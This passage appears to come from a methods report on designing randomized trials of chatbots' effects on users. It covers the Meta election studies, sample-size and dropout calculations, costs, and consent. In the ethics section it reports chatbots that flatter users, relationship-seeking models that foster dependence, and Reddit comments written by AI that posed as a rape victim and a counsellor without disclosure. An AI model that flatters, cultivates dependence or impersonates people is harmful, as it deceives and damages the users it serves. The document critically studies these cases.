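Before the 2020 US presidential election, a team of academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran two large experiments on existing users of these products. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results. The experiments included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the site. The researchers randomly selected 27% of them and offered them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others got $25 for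 deactivating for only the first week, much like the one-day group in Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI.

Meta's involvement gave the researchers data that outsiders could not have collected. Meta deactivated the accounts itself and could see who came back. The team also matched participants to state voting records, which is better than asking people whether they voted. Some participants let the researchers track the apps on their phones.

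Although the six-week group was meant to stay away, between 15% and 20% of them used the site on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the others. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use, as in the banner example. For Facebook the divisor was 0.87, so the reported improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in emotional state corresponds to a difference of about 0.052 between the groups as assigned.

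Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by less than a quarter of the 0.27 that Allcott and colleagues cite for the average psychological intervention. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. People who left either site participated less in politics, mainly online, and people who left Facebook knew less about recent news. Leaving either site had no significant effect on political polarization or turnout, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

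The researchers also analysed their data as if there had been no random assignment, using standard methods for survey data. Compared with the experimental results, these estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. This suggests that a developer can't safely replace an experiment with a statistical analysis of its logs, even with very many users.

The Facebook experiment was large, but its participants were not typical of the site's users. Meta invited 10.6 million people, and about one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's users on characteristics such as education and political party, but people willing to quit Facebook for $25 a week may differ from others in ways that weighting can't fix.

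### Who controlled the research

Meta agreed that the lead academics would have the final say over the analysis plan and the text, that they would take no money from Meta, and that Meta could not block results. Clegg (2023), writing as Meta's president of global affairs, said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

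Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for about three years as its independent rapporteur. He considers the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but calls the arrangement "independence by permission" and doesn't recommend it as a model. He gave several reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the research. The academics could check code but had no access to the raw data on individual users. Meta let them remove features or switch people to a simpler feed, but not design new features that might reduce harm. Meta's researchers also told one team that it could not have data on who followed whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, they mentioned that such data might have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment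 or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The advice may have been innocent, since the experiments were also the easiest to analyse, but the first headlines largely cleared Facebook. Clegg wrote that the studies added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. The journal Science objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed that it went beyond the findings.

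A company can also change the product during a study. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran another experiment in the project, which compared Facebook's normal feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The normal feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. They estimate that the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds fell by about 24% around that time. If that whole drop applied to the experiment, the normal feed would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content without the changes. The correction is uncertain because the two studies defined untrustworthy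 content differently and their periods only partly overlap.

An AI developer could easily cause the same problem by adjusting a system prompt halfway through a trial, even without meaning to influence the result. Outside researchers need a dated record of every change to each version to know what they compared.

### Users who switch to a rival

People can respond to a version they dislike by using another product. In the deactivation experiments, people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiments therefore compare using Facebook or Instagram with using their substitutes, not with going without social media.

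When a developer tests two versions of a chatbot, one can look better than it is because some of its users switch to a rival. Suppose each version is assigned 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely and score 40 on a wellbeing scale, while the other 800 score 70. The average is 64 in both groups, and neither version changes anyone's wellbeing. Version B agrees with people less often, and half of its lonely users leave for a rival that agrees with them more. Average wellbeing among its remaining users is now 66.7, so the developer would see an improvement of 2.7 points, caused only by the loss of 100 lonely users. To avoid this error, the developer has to measure wellbeing for everyone it assigned, including those who left, and ask those who left what they use instead.

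### Effects that spread between users

Standard A/B tests assume that the version one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. Social media companies know that it often does, and they sometimes use this deliberately. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes an experiment that randomly varies how many of a person's Facebook friends see a collapsed comment box. Those friends should comment less, so researchers can test whether people who get less feedback use the site less.

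Chatbot users can affect each other too, for example when two partners each ask for advice about their relationship. Suppose that each partner's use of version B lowers both partners' satisfaction by 5 points. Giving everyone version B would then lower each person's satisfaction by 10 points. But in an A/B test that randomly assigns partners separately, half of the people with version A have a partner with version B. People with version A lose 2.5 points on average and people with version B lose 7.5, so the test shows a difference of only 5 points, half the harm of a full release.

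A developer could measure the full 10 points by assigning both partners to the same version, but usually doesn't know who lives with whom. Colleagues are easier to identify when their employer pays for the accounts. To study habits like Daniel's, a developer could assign each company to one version and survey managers' teams as well as the managers.

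## Sample size, dropout, study length and cost

Surveys, tests without AI and weeks of abstention cost money for each participant, so researchers have to decide how many people they need. If they recruit too few, they will probably miss a real effect, and readers may mistake the result for evidence of safety.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means they accept a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size and, if there is no effect, a one-in-twenty chance of reporting one.

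### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two arms of n people each, and the true effect size is d. If researchers repeated the trial many times with different people, the measured difference between the arms would scatter around d. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error. Measured in standard deviations of the outcome, it is

standard error = √(2/n)

At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of the repeated trials to pass that line, d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So d must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

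n = 2 × 2.80² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 requires 175 people per arm, an effect of 0.2 requires 393, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,570. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required.

Some designs need more people, such as one that assigns whole companies to one version of a chatbot, because colleagues' results will be related. The correction for planted errors from the same reviewer applies here too. With 50 users per company and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the required sample rises from 393 people per arm to 1,356, or 28 companies.

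Comparing effects between groups also requires a large sample. To learn whether a model affects lonely users more than others, researchers have to estimate the effect in each group and subtract one estimate from the other. If the groups are equal in size, each estimate uses half the people, and the difference combines the noise of both. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

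### Which effect to plan for

Nobody knows d before the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws 33 guidelines from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics, suggests planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, since early studies set precedents for later ones. That threshold raises the 15.7 in the formula to 26.6, so a d of 0.3 needs 296 people per arm.

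An effect of 0.3 looks too optimistic for downstream outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 on loneliness when people gave up AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 on satisfaction with other people. A trial with 296 people per arm and the stricter threshold would detect an effect of 0.10 only about 6% of the time.

It makes more sense to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision, which may be very small for a widely used product. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, their loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and the loneliest 10% are above the level that worries doctors. If a new model makes everyone lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, the share above that level rises to 10.9%, an increase of about 900,000 people. Detecting the 0.05 shift would take 6,280 people per arm.

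Researchers often have little basis for choosing the smallest effect their study should be able to detect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment designed to detect an effect of 0.15, which corresponded to a 25% loss of persuasiveness. The researchers thought this was a reasonable minimum but acknowledged that they had no scientific justification for it.

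### Measuring the same people more than once

Measuring people before a trial as well as after it reduces the number of people required. If the two scores correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies that number by 1 − r². Surveying people several times afterwards also helps, because some of the noise in each survey cancels out. With one survey before the trial and k surveys after it starts, and a correlation of r between any two of them, the required number is multiplied by

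(1 + (k − 1)r)/k − r²

With r = 0.7, the savings are large.

| Effect size | One survey at the end | Adding a survey before the trial | Adding one before and having four after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 per arm | 89 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 201 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 | 448 |

Even an unlimited number of surveys after the trial would only reduce the multiplier from 0.285 to 0.21, because a single survey before the trial measures each person's starting point imperfectly. Adding a second survey before the trial would reduce the required sample size more than adding six after it.

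Zhao and colleagues planned to detect an effect of 0.3. They recruited 625 people and expected 20% to drop out. With 250 people remaining in each arm and one unadjusted comparison at the end, the trial would have had about 92% power to detect an effect of 0.3, but only 20% power to detect the effect of 0.10 that they reported.

Repeated measurement made up much of the gap. Participants reported their loneliness once before the trial and four times during it. The published p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect) was 0.028, which implies a standard error of about 0.045. A single unadjusted comparison of all 625 people would have had a standard error of 0.080, so the extra surveys improved precision about as much as tripling the sample would have.

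However, the result is an average over all four surveys, so it understates the final effect if the effect was growing. Zhao and colleagues had also planned a slightly different analysis, which compared only the first and last surveys. If loneliness scores correlate at about 0.75 over three weeks, an estimate of 0.10 from those two surveys would have had a p-value of about 0.09. The change of method may therefore have determined whether the result was significant. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the original plan gave an effect of similar size. This supports their estimate of the effect's size, but it is weaker evidence against chance as an explanation.

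### Why significant results tend to be too large

Even with five surveys, the trial had only about 60% power to detect an effect of 0.10. When power is low, estimates that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

With a standard error of 0.045, an estimate has to exceed 0.088 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05, the trial will reach significance about 20% of the time, and only when chance pushes the estimate well above the true effect. The significant estimates will average 0.11, more than twice the true effect. Low estimates would balance these high ones if researchers published every result and readers gave them equal attention, but in practice significant results get more attention.

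Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.099 is only just above the threshold for statistical significance, so the true effect could easily be smaller. Their follow-up estimate of 0.16 came from only 442 people, and with that sample an estimate had to exceed about 0.13 to be significant. This may partly explain why the later effect looks larger.

The results of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues need similar caution. If its four arms were about equal in size, an unadjusted comparison of two arms had 80% power only for effects of 0.21 or more. The two main significant effects were slightly smaller, at 0.19 and 0.20. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence that effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when other researchers repeat the study. A team repeating the abstention trial should therefore plan for an effect of about 0.05, which would take roughly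 4,000 people with the same surveys.

### What a null result excludes

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the revised account of their four-week trial, report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. About 327 people used each of the three modes of interaction. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that such a comparison has 80% power to detect:

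d = √(15.7 / 327) = 0.22

People's final scores depended strongly on their initial ones, so adjusting for the initial scores would have made the trial more sensitive. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.16 with this adjustment. The result therefore makes large effects of voice or text unlikely, but an effect of 0.10 on loneliness could easily have gone undetected. The trial was even less sensitive to the effects of particular combinations, such as personal conversations in the more engaging voice, because each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people. Without adjustment, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.38 between two combinations.

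Smaller trials can rule out even less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant difference in loneliness among 183 people, but without adjustment, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 standard deviations or more.

*Bloom* (2025), a 54-person study of an app that uses a language model to help people change their habits, was too small to establish whether one version of the app helped people more. Participants improved whichever version they had, with gains of 0.59 to 0.75 standard deviations over the study. The researchers calculate that they could have detected a difference between versions only if it was at least 0.78 standard deviations, and the differences they observed were between about −0.2 and 0.2.

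A null result is much more informative when the confidence interval is narrow. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health had an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. An unadjusted comparison of about 800 people per group would have given an interval about twice as wide, so the surveys before the trial probably narrowed the interval a lot.

To conclude that a new model is no worse than the old one, a developer should plan for a narrow interval. Suppose it treats effects smaller than 0.1 in either direction as negligible. If the two models are identical, it needs about 2,100 people per arm for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls between −0.1 and 0.1. This is a third more than it would need to detect an effect of 0.1. Adjusting for earlier scores reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

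### Rare harms

For harms that either happen to a person or do not, the required number depends on how common they are. If the harm affects a share p₁ of people in one arm and p₂ in the other,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose 0.1% of users of the current model make a serious decision based on a delusion within three months, and a new model would double this to 0.2%. Distinguishing the two rates takes about 23,500 people per arm, who would produce only about 24 cases in one arm and 47 in the other. If the harm were ten times rarer, the trial would need ten times as many people to observe the same number of cases.

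Mistakes in detecting the harm increase the required sample size further. If a questionnaire wrongly identifies 1% of unaffected people as harmed, the apparent rates of harm become about 1.1% and 1.2%, and the trial needs roughly 180,000 people per arm. For rare harms, it is usually worth paying a clinician to interview everyone the questionnaire identifies.

Recruiting people at higher risk also reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If the rates in a higher-risk group are 2% in one arm and 4% in the other, the trial needs only about 1,140 people per arm. Recruiting this way also helps with harms that questionnaires measure on a scale, if those harms are concentrated in a small group. MIT Media Lab found that emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in this way. Suppose a model raises dependence by 0.5 standard deviations in 5% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average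 effect is 0.025 standard deviations, and a trial of ordinary users would need about 25,000 people per arm to detect it. A trial of only the affected group would need 63 per arm, and researchers could find all 126 by screening about 2,500 users.

This works only if researchers can tell in advance who belongs to the group. It also gives no estimate for everyone else, so researchers would have to combine the result with survey data on how many users resemble the participants.

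### People who leave before the end

Dropout reduces power because fewer people provide final measurements. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot study with 299 people, calculates that it could detect an average change as small as 0.16 standard deviations with no dropout, 0.19 with 25% dropout, and 0.23 with 45%. Researchers can compensate by recruiting more people. For example, to finish with 393 people per arm after losing 20%, they need to start with 492 per arm.

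Recruiting more people does not help if those who leave differ from those who stay in ways that affect the result. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) used simulated panel studies to separate this bias from the loss of statistical power. In one simulation, 40% of the treated group and 20% of the comparison group left for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The estimates stayed almost exactly right, and power fell only from 72% to 66%. When people left because the outcome had got worse, the estimates were also biased. Equal dropout rates in both arms do not rule out this bias, because lonely people might leave one arm while the same number of contented people leave the other.

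In the abstention trial, 85.9% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to one day. The two-week group had the harder task, but its completion rate was probably higher because its members could earn an $80 bonus, while people in the one-day group could earn only $5.71.

Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method that assumes people who dropped out were like those who stayed and had given similar earlier answers. That may be true, but researchers can't confirm it from the data. They can instead calculate how wrong the result could be if the assumption is false.

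The most cautious calculation replaces the missing answers with the worst possible values. Suppose that 30% of the people who finished in the two-week arm were lonely, compared with 35% in the one-day arm. If everyone missing from the two-week arm was lonely and nobody missing from the one-day arm was, the shares for the full arms would be 40% and 26%. If the reverse were true, they would be 26% and 52%. Loneliness in the two-week arm, which appeared to be 5 points lower than in the one-day arm, could therefore be anywhere from 26 points lower to 14 points higher. This range is 40 points wide, which is the sum of the two dropout rates.

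Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that anyone who would have finished in the one-day arm would also have finished in the two-week arm. On that assumption, 13.6% of the finishers in the two-week arm (11.7 out of 85.9) would have dropped out of the one-day arm. Nobody knows which ones they are, so researchers recalculate the effect without the loneliest 13.6%, then do the same without the least lonely 13.6% instead. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal changes the arm's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, so a measured effect of −0.10 could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.15. Using people's earlier scores would narrow this to about −0.27 to 0.07, which still includes zero even before allowing for sampling error.

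These extremes are unlikely. Dropout alone could have produced the result only if the people who left the one-day arm were about 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, beyond what their earlier answers predicted. Sociable people may have been too busy to fill in the last survey, but a gap four times as large as the effect seems improbable.

Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Of the 2,539 people Fang and colleagues enrolled, 981 completed the trial. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants through a month of weekday sessions, so a long trial can keep most of its participants. Researchers could pay both arms the same substantial sum for the final survey, whether or not participants followed the instructions about AI. They should also watch dropout in each arm during the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. If people are leaving one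 arm faster, the treatment may be harming them.

### Testing many outcomes

A trial might measure loneliness, mood, trust, dependence and a dozen other outcomes. Even if a model affects none of them, each has a 5% chance of appearing significant. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Comparing several arms increases that chance. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, comparing every pair of modes and every pair of topics on all four outcomes makes 24 comparisons. The chance of at least one false finding would be 71% if they were independent, but they overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.

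The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, each p-value has to be below 0.5% instead of 5%, which requires 70% more people for the same power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Zhao and colleagues used for many of their outcomes, is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false findings among significant results below 5%. For five tests, researchers list the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.01, the second with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. They accept every result up to and including the last one that meets its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, they accept three results, but would accept only one if they divided the threshold by five.

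Zhao and colleagues did not correct the loneliness result for multiple comparisons because they had named loneliness in advance as a separate hypothesis. This is common and defensible, but they had two other primary outcomes, mood and psychological wellbeing, and found no significant effect on either. If the threshold were divided by three, to 0.017, the loneliness result (p = 0.028) would not be significant. By the 0.5% standard in *Principles and Guidelines*, this result and the main ones from Ibrahim and colleagues are only suggestive.

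Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It lets readers distinguish tests the researchers planned from those they added afterwards. The choice of analysis can greatly affect the results. The first version of the report by Fang and colleagues, from March 2025, described significant effects of interaction mode in an analysis that controlled for how long people used the chatbot, but the revised version reports none. Controlling for use has the same weakness as comparing heavy users across conditions, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use.

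*Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming one primary outcome before the trial, together with the smallest effect the trial can detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. For a developer, the primary outcome should be the one that would stop a release. Other outcomes are worth measuring because they may reveal unexpected harms, but a second trial should confirm any such findings. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines produce more reliable results.

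### How long a trial should run

Some effects appear almost at once, while others grow over several weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the shift towards asking AI for advice emerged early and lasted for all three weeks. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, by 7 points out of 100 in the first week and 10 points in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9, so a one-week trial would have understated both gaps.

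Early results can also reflect novelty. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, point out that initial excitement about a tool can skew people's perceptions of it. Over time, people also learn how a system works, adapt it to their needs and find uses its designers did not intend.

When an effect grows over time, a longer trial needs fewer people. Suppose a model raises dependence by 0.02 standard deviations every month, and 5% of the remaining participants leave each month.

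| Length | Effect by the end | People per arm who must finish | People per arm to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 39,250 | 41,300 |
| 3 months | 0.06 | 4,360 | 5,090 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 1,090 | 1,480 |
| 12 months | 0.24 | 273 | 505 |

The year-long trial looks by far the cheapest, but 46% of its participants would drop out, so the possible bias from dropout would be much larger than the effect. The developer would also probably have replaced the model by the end of the trial. If dependence stopped growing after three months, the extra nine months would only add dropout. A six-month trial with about 1,500 people per arm is probably a better compromise here.

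Several measurements during the trial can show whether an effect is still growing when the trial ends. But each extra survey burdens participants and may cause more of them to drop out. Researchers also shouldn't stop the trial at the first significant result. If they test at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as one test passes the 5% threshold, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. They can avoid this by deciding in advance when to test and using a stricter threshold for each test.

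### What a trial costs

The payments in the abstention trial are public. Each person could earn $22.25 for completing all the surveys, and the bonus for following the instructions was $80 in the two-week arm and $5.71 in the one-day arm. If everyone had earned the maximum, the total would have been

625 × $22.25 + 306 × $80 + 319 × $5.71 ≈ $40,200

The real total was probably nearer $30,000, because some participants dropped out or broke the rules. Fang and colleagues paid each participant $100, or about $98,000 for the 981 who completed their trial.

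Payments to participants are only part of the budget.

| Cost | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screening questions and the recruitment platform's fees | Narrow criteria: Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 |
| Staff | Designing the trial, answering participants' questions, analysing the data | More arms, more surveys and a longer trial |
| Software | Assigning people, recording use, blocking other AI services | Bugs, and updates to browsers or to the product |
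| Computing | Running the models and any AI graders | Heavy use, long conversations and large models |
| Expert measurement | Clinical interviews, or marking tests done without AI | Outcomes that a questionnaire can't capture |

Computing may be one of the smaller costs. If 1,000 people send ten messages a day for 90 days, and the model processes 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per message, computing for the whole trial costs $5,400 at $2 per million tokens. Software costs are harder to predict, because a tool has to keep working for months while the products around it change. Long and colleagues list bug fixes, recruitment and keeping participants among the main obstacles to long studies. A developer that already runs A/B tests has much of the necessary software, so its costs should be lower than a university's.

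Staff often cost more than participants. Suppose a trial like the one by Zhao and colleagues takes nine months of a researcher's time and four months of an engineer's, at $12,000 a month each. Staff would then cost $156,000, and the $40,200 for participants would be about a fifth of the total. Adding 375 participants would cost about $24,000. This would raise the budget by 12% and increase the power to detect an effect of 0.10 from about 60% to 80%.

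## Consent, risk to participants and privacy

Researchers may have to expose people to a chatbot's behaviour to show that it harms them, so a trial that finds harm has usually caused some. The estimates by Kirk and colleagues imply that their trial caused about 35 cases of a possible dependency pattern among the roughly 800 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model, though many were probably mild. Commercial models were already fairly relationship-seeking, and there was little evidence about how a month of using them affected people.

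### When exposing people is defensible

A trial should expose people to a behaviour only if competent people disagree about whether it is harmful. If everyone already knows that it is, the trial hurts people and teaches nobody anything. For example, once several trials have found that flattery makes people less willing to apologize, another trial that adds flattery is hard to justify. Researchers could instead start with a product that already flatters people and give a random half of its users a version that flatters less. This still estimates the effect of flattery, and the researchers don't knowingly give anyone a worse product than they would have had anyway.

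Researchers still need participants' consent when experts are uncertain which option is better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) mentions a historic trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even if doctors did not know which operation treated cancer better, many women would have cared which one they got.

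The risk to participants should be small and reversible. Ten minutes a day for a month, with adults who can stop whenever they like, is easier to defend than a year of unlimited access to an AI companion. The trial also has to be large enough to give a clear result, because a trial that is too small exposes people to risk without reducing uncertainty much.

Kirk and colleagues obtained approval from bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. All participants were adults and gave informed consent. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that participants could press to end the session and alert the researchers. The researchers gave participants educational material each week and, at the end, explained the purpose of the study and provided resources on relationships with AI.

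Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about acute distress, but much less so about dependence. Someone who is slowly becoming attached to a chatbot has no obvious reason to report harm, and will probably say they enjoyed the study. The researchers measured depression and anxiety only before and after the month, so they could not have used the scale to notice someone getting worse in the second week. Researchers studying slow harms need to check on participants regularly, even if no one complains.

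To measure influence, one of the trial's weekly tasks had participants discuss how willing they were to continue in the study. The freedom to leave is one of a participant's main protections, so any study that lets an AI influence whether people stay should also give them a way to leave without discussing it with the AI.

### Research and product testing

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users do not consent to A/B tests and rarely know about them. It describes the risk as usually minimal, since most tests compare messages or formats. For sensitive topics or possibly manipulative messages, it suggests using a website the researchers control, where they can ask for consent beforehand or explain the study afterwards.

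Medicine has a similar grey area. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement rather than research, even if patients are randomly assigned. This seems right because the risk to people matters more than how they were assigned. A team that can compare two menu layouts without a consent form needs one to test whether a companion voice makes lonely people dependent, even if it runs both tests with the same software.

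### The Facebook emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Software left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group of users and some containing negative words for another. Comparison groups had posts left out at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and the researchers never saw the text. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect size of only 0.02.

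Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the journal PNAS in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study. They wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Cornell's review board had decided that the project was outside its authority because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

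After critics questioned this, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US policy on protecting research participants. He defended the decision to publish the paper, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

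Accepting a general policy is a poor substitute for consent, because people can't weigh the risks of an experiment nobody has described to them. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible for the study, so participants could have included people who were already depressed. The average effect was tiny, but the researchers did not know that beforehand. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

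### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich went further between November 2024 and March 2025. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes AI-written comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three approaches. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model imitated comments that had changed people's minds.

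None of the posters had consented. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. The moderators' statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

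The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university said the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

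The moderators complained and asked the university to prevent publication. The lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

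Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a serious argument from the researchers, who said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also checked every comment before posting it, and the people they answered had asked for counterarguments. They could still have recruited volunteers for a similar forum and told them that some of their opponents might be AI. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, making the results less realistic, but that loss does not seem large enough to justify having an AI pose as a rape survivor.

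The experiment also put the rest of the forum at risk. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Even if every poster had consented, they could not have accepted this risk for everyone else, so the researchers also needed the community's agreement. The moderators say they would have refused to give it.

It is also unclear how much anyone learned from the experiment, and Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." Between 9% and 18% of the AI comments received a mark for changing the poster's view, compared with 3% of human comments. But the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared, which left 478 of the 1,061, and they did not report checking whether any changes of opinion lasted.

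### Releasing a change to everyone is also an experiment

Strict rules for trials can backfire, because a developer can avoid them by not running trials. When a developer releases an untested change, every user is exposed to it without having consented, and without a comparison group the developer might never find out whether it did harm. If a warmer model raised the share of users who become dependent from 5% to 7%, a trial with 2,200 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase and would make about 44 extra people dependent. Releasing the model to 10 million users without a trial would make 200,000 extra people dependent.

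Public criticism of experiments can push companies to make a change for everyone without testing it. Meyer and colleagues describe the criticism Pearson Education received after it randomly gave schools different versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Students without the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had anticipated the criticism, it might have added the messages for everyone.

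In 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues found that people often judged an experiment less appropriate than either of the policies it compared. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections. The director either printed safety precautions on doctors' badges, displayed them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one of the two methods. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers also analysed people's comments in four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that the people affected had not consented or had no notice of it, compared with under 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone. The descriptions did not mention consent in either case.

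Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments as such. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn report six studies in which people found a corporate experiment no less acceptable than its worst policy, even when the experiment involved deception and lack of consent. The two sets of results can be compatible. Suppose half of people dislike badges and the other half dislike posters. Each person gives 5 to the policy they like and 2 to both the policy they dislike and an experiment that includes the two. Each policy then averages 3.5 and the experiment averages 2, although nobody dislikes the experiment more than the policy they like least.

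*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that correcting a statistical problem removes the experiment-aversion effect in the seven scenarios tested from Meyer and colleagues. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replies to a different critique, by Mazar and colleagues, whose direct replication reproduced the original pattern. On average, people do seem to rate some experiments below either of the policies being compared, but why they do so and how widely this applies remain disputed.

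Another, more principled objection to random assignment is that it treats equal people unequally. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* makes this point and describes trials in Kenya and South Africa in which some people who received no money thought this unfair. The objection is weaker when nobody knows which version of a product is better, and a developer can give everyone the better one afterwards.

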